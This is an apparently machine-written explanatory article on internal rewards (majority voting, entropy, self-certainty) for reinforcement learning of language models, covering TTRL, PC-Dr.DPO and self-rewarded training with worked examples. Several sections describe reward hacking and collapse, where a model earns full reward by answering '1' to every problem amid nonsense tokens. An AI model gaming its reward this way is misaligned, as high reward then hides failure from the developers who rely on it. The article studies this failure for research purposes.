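# How reliable are internal rewards? Consistency, entropy and self-certainty in reinforcement learning for language models with scarce data

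## Reinforcement learning with too few labels, and rewards taken from the model itself

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and picking one token after another. Developers first train the model on very large collections of text. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to problems, a procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. If a problem has a checkable answer, as in school mathematics, the procedure can compare the model's answer with a trusted solution. An *internal reward* is a training score computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities, such as how often it reaches the same answer over several attempts, so it needs no trusted solution. Internal rewards take little effort to obtain and work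 on problems that nobody has solved. However, they also rise whenever the model becomes more confident in its answers, whether or not those answers are correct, and this causes most of the problems with them.

### Training on a trusted answer

Suppose a mathematics problem has the trusted answer 15, called the *gold label*. The model writes a group of complete solutions, each called a *rollout*. The rollouts differ because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. A script then extracts the final answer from each rollout and assigns a *gold reward* of 1 if it matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. The script does not check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches 15 through two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as a correct derivation.

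To turn these ones and zeros into a change in the model, many researchers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each rollout with the prediction. The second model is often about as large as the first, which makes it expensive. GRPO drops it and compares each rollout with the average of its own group. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

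$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on learning. The method works well with gold rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a model with 7 billion parameters from 82.9% to 88.2% on one benchmark and from 46.8% to 51.7% on another.

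The optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to increase a quantity that it works out for each token and then averages, first over the tokens of a rollout, then over the group, then over problems. For token $t$ of rollout $i$ the quantity is

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}.$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability under the model divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}$ limited to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping stops any one batch of rollouts from changing the model too much. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a well-rewarded rollout contributes nothing further to the update once its probability has grown by 20%. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024, since revised) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that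 the original GRPO makes a single update per batch. The ratio is then still 1, so clipping has no effect.

The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. GRPO estimates it token by token:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

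In this formula $\pi_\theta$ is the token's probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model before this training. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The penalty is $0.19\beta$ for a token whose probability has doubled and $0.31\beta$ for one whose probability has halved, and it pulls both back toward their reference values. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference copy. Some developers leave the penalty out. Wang and colleagues give the language models OLMo 3 and Magistral as examples, both trained on answers that a program could check.

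Clipping and the KL penalty limit how much the model changes during training. The reward alone determines the signs of the advantages, and these signs set the direction of the change.

### Two kinds of scarcity

This procedure needs gold labels, problems and rollouts, and any of them can run short. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, distinguish two kinds of scarcity. External scarcity is a lack of costly supervision, such as expert annotations, human preferences and worked solutions. Internal scarcity is a lack of experience generated by the model, meaning too few rollouts, rollouts that are too short, or too small a budget for exploration. "Internal" here describes the data, so a training run with internal scarcity may still use gold rewards. A small set of problems falls partly under both kinds, because it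 limits the number of labels and the variety of rollouts.

Internal rewards are attractive when trusted labels are scarce. A script can grade a million rollouts, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that each new problem still needs its own answer or test, and these are expensive in expert fields. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable answers may become infeasible to obtain once models match or surpass human experts in a field. Problems without answers are much easier to find, and internal rewards make it possible to train on them, including on the questions of a test that will be used to evaluate the model.

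A shortage of problems or rollouts is another reason to use internal rewards. The gold reward is a single bit at the end of a long text. On a hard problem all eight rollouts may fail, which makes every advantage zero and wastes the computing time. Confidence scores hardly ever tie, so every group produces some update and a developer on a small budget gets a signal from each rollout. Yu and colleagues list sparse rewards among the reasons to look for signals inside the model. They also report on One-shot RLVR, an experiment in which training on a single problem worked about as well as training on 7,500. If one problem is enough, much of the gain probably comes from abilities the model already had, and a reward that only draws out those abilities seems more reasonable.

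Easing one of these shortages can worsen the other, though, because measuring agreement between rollouts requires many rollouts. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to each problem for a vote, then trains on 32 of them. This saves a label but uses a lot of computation, which is why some researchers prefer rewards that need only one response.

### Agreement and confidence

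He et al. sort internal rewards into two families. Rewards in the first family measure agreement between rollouts. In the simplest version, which Zuo et al. use, a script finds the most frequent final answer in the group and uses it as a *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for the gold label. Rollouts that end in this answer earn 1 and the others earn 0.

The second family measures confidence within a rollout. At each position the model produces a probability distribution over its vocabulary. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens, so low entropy means a confident prediction. *Self-certainty* is the average divergence of these distributions from a uniform one, where all tokens are equally probable. Rewarding low entropy or high self-certainty favours text in which the model is seldom uncertain about the next token. These rewards don't need a final answer that a script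 can extract and compare, so they apply to tasks where a vote is impossible.

Both families assume that confident answers are more likely to be correct. A decent argument for this is that solutions can go wrong in many different ways, while correct ones must reach the same answer. Yu and colleagues describe a method called CoVo that relies on correct reasoning paths converging and incorrect ones scattering. The argument fails when errors have a common cause. If a problem's wording makes one particular misreading likely, most rollouts may share it, and the wrong answer will win the vote. For the second family, Yang and colleagues warn that low entropy is not a probability of being correct unless someone has calibrated it or tied it to outside evidence.

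With GRPO, the assumption has to hold within each problem, because the advantage compares a rollout only with others for the same problem. It does not help if the model is confident on easy problems and unsure on hard ones. Voting requires the most frequent answer to the problem to be correct, and a confidence reward requires the problem's correct rollouts to score higher than its incorrect ones.

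Dividing by the standard deviation also turns small differences in reward, which may be noise, into full-sized updates. Three rollouts with self-certainty scores of 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 receive advantages of about -1.22, 0 and +1.22, the same as rollouts with scores of 1, 2 and 3. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 3 left the division out to avoid inflating the advantages on problems whose rewards barely vary.

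Both ideas are older than their use as rewards for language models. Self-consistency decoding, which Wang and others proposed in 2022, samples several solutions and returns the most common answer, without any training. In the same year, Huang and others fine-tuned a model on its own solutions, selected by majority vote. He and colleagues trace the use of confidence to work on classifiers and to the principle that a boundary between classes should run through regions with few examples. Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimisation (2004) applied this principle by pushing a classifier towards confident predictions, and Lee's pseudo-labelling (2013) used the classifier's most confident predictions as labels.

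A wrong vote matters more in training than in self-consistency decoding, where it produces only one wrong answer. In training, it also changes the model that generates the next vote.

### When the majority is wrong

In the earlier problem, whose gold label is 15, five of eight rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15. The majority reward has a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.625\times0.375}\approx0.484$. The gold reward has a mean of 0.375 and the same standard deviation.

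| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority reward | Advantage from majority reward | Gold reward | Advantage from gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | -0.77 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | -1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |

Every sign is the opposite of what the gold reward would give, so the optimiser makes the five wrong solutions more likely and the three correct ones less likely, with updates of the same size. This happens whenever a group contains only two different answers, one of them correct, and the wrong one wins the vote, because the majority reward is then one minus the gold reward on every rollout. When the correct answer wins, the two rewards are identical and the model trains just as it would with the gold label.

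The error also tends to grow with training. After the update 12 is more probable, so the next group may contain six or seven rollouts that end in it. Once all eight do, every reward is 1, the maximum, even though every answer is wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward can't correct the error. Only the KL penalty, if the developer kept one, still pulls the model towards its starting point. A confidence reward doesn't depend on a vote, but it reinforces the same error if the solutions ending in 12 happen to be the more confident ones.

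### Measuring the reward and naming its failures

Researchers who have gold labels can withhold them during training and use them afterwards to check the internal reward. The table shows the usual measures for the eight rollouts above.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ratio | Share of rollouts that give the most frequent answer | 62.5% |
| Label accuracy | Share of problems whose pseudo-label equals the gold label | 0% (one problem, wrong) |
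| Reward accuracy | Share of rollouts whose internal reward equals the gold reward | 0% (none of eight) |
| pass@1 | Share of correct responses, averaged over samples and problems | 37.5% |
| maj@n | Share of problems on which the majority of n samples is correct | 0% (n = 8) |

A developer without gold labels can compute only the first. Label accuracy and maj@n are the same quantity when computed from the same samples. Papers tend to use "label accuracy" for the quality of the training signal and "maj@n" for the performance of the model.

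Label accuracy can be much lower than reward accuracy. Zuo and colleagues found a label accuracy of 37% and a reward accuracy of 92% at the start of a training run. Suppose that the wrong answer 12 becomes the pseudo-label with only two votes out of eight, and that the other six rollouts give six different wrong answers. Those six rollouts receive a reward of 0, as they would under the gold reward, so reward accuracy is 75% even though the pseudo-label is wrong.

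Even when reward accuracy is high, meaning that most rollouts got the right score, the resulting update can still be bad. Here, the gold reward would have given all eight rollouts 0 and left the model unchanged. The majority reward gives the two rollouts ending in 12 an advantage of +1.73 each, so the only answer it reinforces is a wrong one.

*Sharpening* means moving probability towards the answers that the model already favours, whether they are right or wrong. The *model prior* is what the model favours before this training, and in particular how well its confidence tracks correctness. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while harming it. For example, a model can earn the maximum majority reward by giving the same answer to every problem, because its rollouts then always agree. *Collapse* is the late stage of training in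 which the internal reward stays high while accuracy falls, often with repeated text or one answer for everything.

*Credit assignment* means deciding what a reward should strengthen or weaken, and it arises at three levels. At the problem level, it means deciding which problems should shape the update and how strongly. A problem with a wrong pseudo-label should have no weight, but the vote gives no way to identify such a problem. At the response level, the sign of the advantage determines whether a response is strengthened or weakened, and the worked example shows how that can fail. At the token level, credit assignment means finding which steps of a solution deserve the credit.

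As Wang and colleagues stress, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whereas PPO's advantages vary by position. If a solution reasons soundly for forty lines and makes a mistake in the forty-first, GRPO therefore penalizes all forty-one. With gold rewards this error tends to average out over many rollouts, because sound steps appear more often in solutions that succeed. With a reversed reward those successful solutions are penalized, so the averaging discourages sound steps.

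### An open problem in the 2026 survey

Yu and colleagues list the reliability of internal rewards first among their open challenges. They argue that reinforcement learning with scarce data relies heavily on consistency, entropy and heuristics such as correct formatting and response length. These signals are often noisy and vulnerable to reward hacking or collapse, which makes credit assignment hard to trust. The survey also reports disagreement about whether to reward low or high entropy. Some researchers reward low entropy because they think a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and errs mainly through uncertainty when it writes. Others reward exploration and higher relative entropy because they expect a model trained only for confidence to settle too early on what it can already do.

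The survey suggests two remedies, more robust rewards for intermediate steps and hybrid designs that combine several signals. It reviews other people's work, so it offers no measurements of how often or how soon internal rewards fail.

He and colleagues did run experiments, and they are more pessimistic. Accuracy rose and then fell under every internal reward they tried, and the timing depended mainly on the model prior and much less on engineering choices. A better-designed internal signal might solve the problem if the main defect is noise. But if the main defect is sharpening, a more precise measure of the model's confidence would still amplify whatever the model was confident about, and a lasting fix would need evidence from outside the model.

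## Majority voting on a small unlabelled test set

Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers, before being scored on them. The test can be as small as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

### The algorithm

One round of TTRL does the following for each question in the batch:

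1. The model writes 64 solutions. The sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, is 0.6 for most models and 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and for models that already have extensive reasoning training.
2. A script extracts the final answers, takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label, and gives 1 to the solutions that match it and 0 to the rest.
3. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions.

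The next round's votes come from the updated model, whereas older self-training methods collected votes once, from the starting model, and then fine-tuned on them.

Zuo and colleagues trained on each benchmark separately. They made 10 passes over MATH-500 (500 competition problems), 30 over AMC (83 problems from an easier competition than AIME) and 80 over AIME 2024. The fourth benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions.

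### How much accuracy rose

The table gives accuracy before and after TTRL, in percent. Each figure is pass@1, averaged over 16 solutions per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
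| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a model with extensive reasoning training, also improved, from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. A separate study, *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026), also found gains from TTRL, averaging 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, each run three times with different random seeds.

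Some of this gain probably has little to do with mathematics. In Mehrish and Vascon's runs, Mistral-Nemo rose from 3.3% to 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond. Random guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options, so the model may have learned little more than to state an option in the expected form. Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty level also suggest this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of middle difficulty, which would be odd if mathematical ability were the limit. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, under a cap of 3,072, and 624 afterwards. A likely explanation is that many of the early responses continued until they hit the cap.

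TTRL can raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial majority vote, which would be the limit if training only taught the model to give its most common answer every time. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its initial 16-sample majority vote, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its initial 64-sample vote on every benchmark in the comparison. These gains require a model to solve some problems on which its initial vote was wrong. Zuo and colleagues attribute them to repeated voting, since the majority answers become more accurate as the model improves. What the model learns on one problem may also help it with another.

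A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems when it trains on its own majority answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Haoyu Wang, Ru Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked which MATH-500 problems a model solved during this training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still solved about 90% of the problems that its initial majority vote had solved, and it solved some that the initial vote had got wrong.

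TTRL's improvement over plain voting depends heavily on the model. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, compared the two on MATH-500 and also trained the same models on gold labels. The trained results in the table are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, majority vote | After TTRL, one answer | After gold-label training, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
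| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.0 | 65.5 | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 73.4 | 77.0 | 87.9 |

For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, voting without training gives 27.5 of the 31.1 points that TTRL adds, and training on gold labels adds nearly 11 points more than TTRL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains far more from TTRL than from voting and ends within 1.3 points of gold-label training. Zuo and colleagues reported that TTRL comes close to training on gold labels, but they tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the more favourable of the two models. Vakada and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose model's pseudo-labels are noisier.

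### Where it failed

TTRL did little for models that started out very weak on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0% in Zuo and colleagues' runs, and DeepSeek-Math-7B fell from 2.6% to 1.7% in Mehrish and Vascon's. Neither drop means much on its own, because both are smaller than the 3.3 points that one AIME problem is worth. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's drop on GPQA-Diamond is a bit more convincing because both groups observed it (29.1% to 27.7%, and 23.5% to 21.2%).

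Difficulty also matters within a benchmark. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level of MATH-500 separately, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. They attribute this to the model's prior knowledge, saying it knew too little about the hard problems to learn much from its own votes. On AIME 2024, the same model scored 20.0% both before and after TTRL when it always chose the most probable token (the "before" figure comes from another paper), although its accuracy under random sampling doubled. Sharpening would produce this result, since the model would give answers it already favoured more often without its first choices solving more problems.

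Unsuitable settings can also ruin a run. Two of Zuo and colleagues' attempts on AIME 2024 failed because of the temperature or the batch size, and entropy stayed high throughout both. A developer could spot such a failure without gold labels. A run that settles on wrong answers is much harder to spot, because agreement rises as it would in a successful run.

Haoyu Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, scoring every run at its last checkpoint because a developer without gold labels can't know when accuracy peaked. Across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, TTRL finished below the untrained model in four and collapsed in three. In the worst of the four, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

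### Correct rewards from a wrong label

TTRL worked on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B even though most of the pseudo-labels were wrong at the start of the run. Zuo and colleagues explain this by "lucky hits", the correct rewards that a wrong pseudo-label still produces. Suppose the gold answer is 20 and eight rollouts answer 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 9 and 7. The vote picks 12, so the three rollouts that answered 12 incorrectly receive a reward of 1. The other five receive 0, which is correct because their answers are also wrong, so five of the eight rewards are right.

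In general, if the vote on a problem is right, every reward is right. If the vote is wrong, two groups of rollouts get the wrong reward: those that gave the winning answer and those that gave the gold answer. With $s_{\text{vote}}$ and $s_{\text{gold}}$ for their shares of the group,

$$\text{reward accuracy when the vote is wrong}=1-s_{\text{vote}}-s_{\text{gold}}.$$

In the example this is $1-3/8-0=5/8$. He et al. define reward accuracy the same way, but their example of a lucky hit is a correct response outvoted by a wrong majority. That response earns 0 where the gold label would give 1, so under their own formula it counts as an error. A lucky hit must be a wrong answer that differs from the wrong pseudo-label.

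The formula also implies that the model's answers on AIME 2024 were widely scattered. At the start of this run, 92% of the rewards were right although only 37% of the labels were correct. For that to happen, the winning answer and the gold answer together must have made up only about 13% of rollouts on the problems with a wrong vote. This fits Zuo and colleagues' observation that the most common answer accounted for 16.6% of the model's predictions. A weak model that makes many different mistakes can therefore get more accurate rewards than a better model that keeps making the same one.

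Reward accuracy is lower when the wrong answers are less scattered. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which puts rewards into the prompt without updating the model's parameters, reports a reward accuracy of 71.7% on AIME 2024, with 16.6% of the labels correct. By the same arithmetic, about a third of the rollouts on wrongly labelled problems got the wrong reward. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.4% for TTRL with Qwen3-1.7B on the same benchmark.

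An update can be bad even when most rewards are right, because the few wrong ones may go to the only answer the update reinforces. Shen and colleagues checked how many reward errors are of this kind by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 and comparing every reward with the gold one. Reward accuracy was 94.7% in the first 15 updates and 94.2% in the last 15, so it didn't improve with training. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the errors were rewards for incorrect responses, and the rest were correct responses that earned no reward.

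Lucky hits also become rarer as the model grows more consistent. If all the rollouts for a problem agree on a wrong answer, $s_{\text{vote}}$ is 1 and every reward is wrong. Once this is true of every wrongly labelled problem, reward accuracy has fallen to label accuracy. Zuo and colleagues' AIME run had not reached this point, because reward accuracy stayed above 75% while label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%.

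### Two sources of voting error

Haoyu Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. In *population-majority bias*, the answer the model gives most often overall is wrong, so the vote would select it even with unlimited rollouts. In *finite-rollout variation*, the answer the model gives most often overall is not the most frequent one in the particular sample of rollouts.

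They work with problems that have only two possible answers and with an odd number of rollouts $m$, so that ties can't occur. The model is held fixed, which means that the analysis applies afresh after each update. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single rollout is correct. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong ($\rho<1/2$) and 0 if it is right. Let $V_m$ be the probability that the vote among $m$ rollouts differs from the model's most common answer. The probability $U_m$ that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

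$$U_m=(1-B)V_m+B(1-V_m)=B+(1-2B)V_m.$$

When the most common answer is right, the label is wrong only if the sample misses that answer, so $U_m=V_m$. When the most common answer is wrong, the label is right only if the sample misses it, so $U_m=1-V_m$.

More rollouts make a miss less likely. For the vote to go against the model's most common answer, the share of correct rollouts has to land on the other side of one half from its expected value $\rho$, and so has to be off by at least $|\rho-1/2|$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

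$$V_m\le \exp\!\big(-2m(\rho-\tfrac12)^2\big).$$

The table compares a model that is right 60% of the time on a problem with one that is right 40% of the time.

| Rollouts | Voting error at $\rho=0.6$ | Voting error at $\rho=0.4$ | Upper bound on $V_m$ (both cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 98% |
| 15 | about 21% | about 79% | 74% |
| 63 | about 5% | about 95% | 28% |

The bound is loose, but it correctly shows that $V_m$ shrinks exponentially. The extra rollouts are well worth having at $\rho=0.6$ but do harm at $\rho=0.4$, because the correct answer can then win only if the sample is unrepresentative, which is less likely with a larger sample.

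An average over a test set can hide this harm. Suppose each rollout is correct with probability 0.6 on 70% of the problems and 0.4 on the other 30%. Going from 15 to 63 rollouts lowers the overall share of wrong labels from about 39% to about 32%, even though labels on the second group are wrong more often. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the same warning about choosing the number of votes on a set where the model's favourite answer is mostly right. No number of rollouts can bring the overall error in this example below 30%. Haoyu Wang and colleagues' bound on the trained model's loss also has a separate term for the share of problems where the favourite answer is wrong, and this term doesn't shrink with more rollouts or training pairs.

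Real mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, and then the correct one can win with much less than half of the votes. What counts is the margin $\Delta$, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong one. For $K$ possible answers and a positive margin, Vakada and colleagues show that

$$U_m\le (K-1)\exp\!\big(-m\Delta^2/2\big).$$

When $K=2$, $\Delta = 2\rho-1$ and this bound is the same as before. The number of rollouts needed for a reliable vote grows as $1/\Delta^2$. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) also derives this rate. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of rollouts needed, so a close vote takes many rollouts to settle even when the correct answer is ahead.

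The limited experimental evidence agrees with the theory. Vakada and colleagues found that label accuracy on 64 MATH-500 problems rose with the number of rollouts. Haoyu Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts, and the larger groups gave steadier labels and progress.

### Smaller updates for weak votes

Haoyu Wang and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can detect population-majority bias without outside information, so they designed a method for finite-rollout variation only. The method, Prompt-Conditional Distributionally Robust DPO (PC-Dr.DPO), builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In PC-Dr.DPO, the preferred response in each pair ends in the pseudo-label and the other does not.

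The method measures vote strength by $\kappa$, the share of rollouts that give the winning answer, and uses it to decide how much each pair counts. For pair $i$, let $\nu_i$ be a number between 0 and 1 that is 0.5 at the start of a round and rises as the model comes to favour the preferred response. The weight of the pair is

$$w_i=\frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{1/\beta}},\qquad \beta=2\kappa.$$

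A weak vote makes $\beta$ small, which shifts weight towards pairs that the model already ranks in line with the pseudo-label. The model has little left to learn from these pairs, so the update is smaller. Take two pairs with $\nu$ of 0.8 and 0.4. If the winner has 75% of the votes, the weights are about 0.61 and 0.39. If it has 25%, they are 0.8 and 0.2. The size of the update has an upper limit proportional to $\sum_i w_i(1-\nu_i)$, which is 0.35 for the strong vote and 0.28 for the weak one. A problem with a weak vote therefore still affects the model, but somewhat less. At the first gradient step of each round, every $\nu_i$ is 0.5, so all pairs have equal weight and vote strength has no effect.

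After the first round, PC-Dr.DPO chooses each pseudo-label by score instead of by vote count. It scores each rollout by how much more probable the last update made it, adds up the scores for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. It also stores the rollouts for a problem the first time they all give the same answer. If a later pseudo-label contradicts the stored answer, the model trains on the stored rollouts instead. Removing this store lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

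PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other methods, including TTRL, in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. A count from the results table gives 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed, which it is generous to call matches. Five of the 18 wins are by less than a point, and the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs. The clearest improvement is on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO and 10.9% with TTRL.

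It is also hard to say how much of the improvement comes from vote strength, because TTRL uses GRPO and PC-Dr.DPO uses DPO. An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct provides limited evidence. When $\beta$ was held constant instead of being adjusted for vote strength, PC-Dr.DPO's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, below TTRL's 44.8%. On MATH-500 it fell only from 73.3% to 72.3%, still above TTRL's 70.9%. PC-Dr.DPO's advantage over TTRL therefore seems to have depended on the adjustment on AMC but not on MATH-500.

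### Confident wrong majorities

Vote strength indicates how likely the same answer is to win again with fresh rollouts, but not whether that answer is correct. With two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time on a problem and a model that is right 10% of the time both produce votes split around 90% to 10%. The vote counts follow the same distribution in both cases, so no formula based only on the counts can distinguish them.

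Strong votes can still be right more often than weak ones on average, as Vakada and colleagues found on their 64 MATH-500 problems. But this pattern depends on the model prior and can fail on a harder test. PC-Dr.DPO relies on it. A strong majority for a wrong answer gets a high $\beta$, and therefore less damping than a correct answer that wins narrowly. If the rollouts become unanimous, the method stores the wrong answer and makes it harder for later votes to replace.

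Haoyu Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost none of the pseudo-labels were correct at any stage, yet the winning answer's average share of the votes rose throughout training to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. This is one of the two combinations of model and test set in which every method collapsed, including PC-Dr.DPO.

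## Majority voting over a long training run

TTRL trains a model on a few dozen to a few hundred questions and scores it on the same ones. To build a generally better model, a developer would train on thousands of problems and test on different ones. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with nearly the same algorithm, called self-rewarded training (SRT). For several hundred updates, the model improved about as fast as one trained on gold labels. On the largest set of problems, it then collapsed, and by the end it gave the answer "1" to every question.

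### How self-rewarded training works

For each update, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a majority vote sets the rewards as in TTRL. Solutions without a readable answer don't count in the vote, and the script discards a problem if none of its solutions has one. Unlike TTRL, SRT trains on every solution it samples for the vote, so it takes no more compute than gold-label training with groups of the same size.

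Shafayat and colleagues used a similar method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), instead of GRPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other 31 rollouts from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If 20 of the 32 rollouts match the pseudo-label, each of the 20 has an advantage of $1-19/31\approx+0.39$, and each of the other 12 has $0-20/31\approx-0.65$. The signs are the same as under GRPO, so a wrong majority harms training in the same way. They also subtracted a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 from the reward.

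They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and 17,398 problems from DAPO, a harder collection taken mostly from a website for competition training. They tested each model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, averaging accuracy over 32 solutions per problem.

### Early gains and a single answer

SRT's best accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's on all three training sets (MATH, AIME and DAPO). On MATH and AIME, it matched the accuracy of gold-label training within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, SRT matched gold-label training at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell substantially. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that gold-label training eventually reached.

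One pass over DAPO takes almost 1,090 updates at 16 problems per update. Accuracy therefore began to fall before the model had seen every problem once, so repeated training on the same problems can't have caused the fall. A similar collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes, or about 1,500 updates.

When accuracy fell on DAPO, the internal reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 updates, the responses consisted of a few unrelated tokens around a boxed 1. For example, the collapsed model wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1 when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The starting model had begun an orderly derivation but reached the length limit before getting to the correct answer, which is eight.

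This response earns full reward because all 32 rollouts for every problem end in 1, which makes every vote unanimous. A model that solved every problem every time would earn the same reward, but answering 1 is much easier to learn because it doesn't require using the problem at all. The other tokens can be nonsense because the script ignores them.

The KL penalty opposes this change only very weakly. Going from 40% agreement to full agreement adds 0.6 to the average reward. With a coefficient of 0.001, the divergence summed over a response would have to reach 600 to cancel that gain, which is enormous for a dozen tokens.

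Shafayat and colleagues show that giving the same answer to every problem is one of the best policies under this reward, but not that training must produce it. A model also earns full reward if it gives different answers to different problems but always repeats the same wrong answer to each one. The number of training problems seems to affect which outcome occurs.

### Early stopping, fixed labels and easier problems

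Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse, the simplest of which was to stop training early. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with gold labels, and tracked accuracy on it during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every test set, so a small labelled set is enough to choose the stopping point. However, early stopping still requires some gold labels, and it only preserves the peak accuracy, which on DAPO was well below that of training with gold labels.

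They also tried computing the majority votes once, from the untrained model, and keeping them as fixed pseudo-labels. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to SRT's. The model can no longer earn a reward on every problem by always answering 1, because that answer is rewarded only where the stored label is 1. However, wrong labels are never corrected. Fixing the labels reduced accuracy only a little in these experiments, even though Zuo and colleagues had credited repeated voting with taking TTRL beyond its initial majority vote. The small loss suggests that most of SRT's gain came from what the untrained model's votes already contained.

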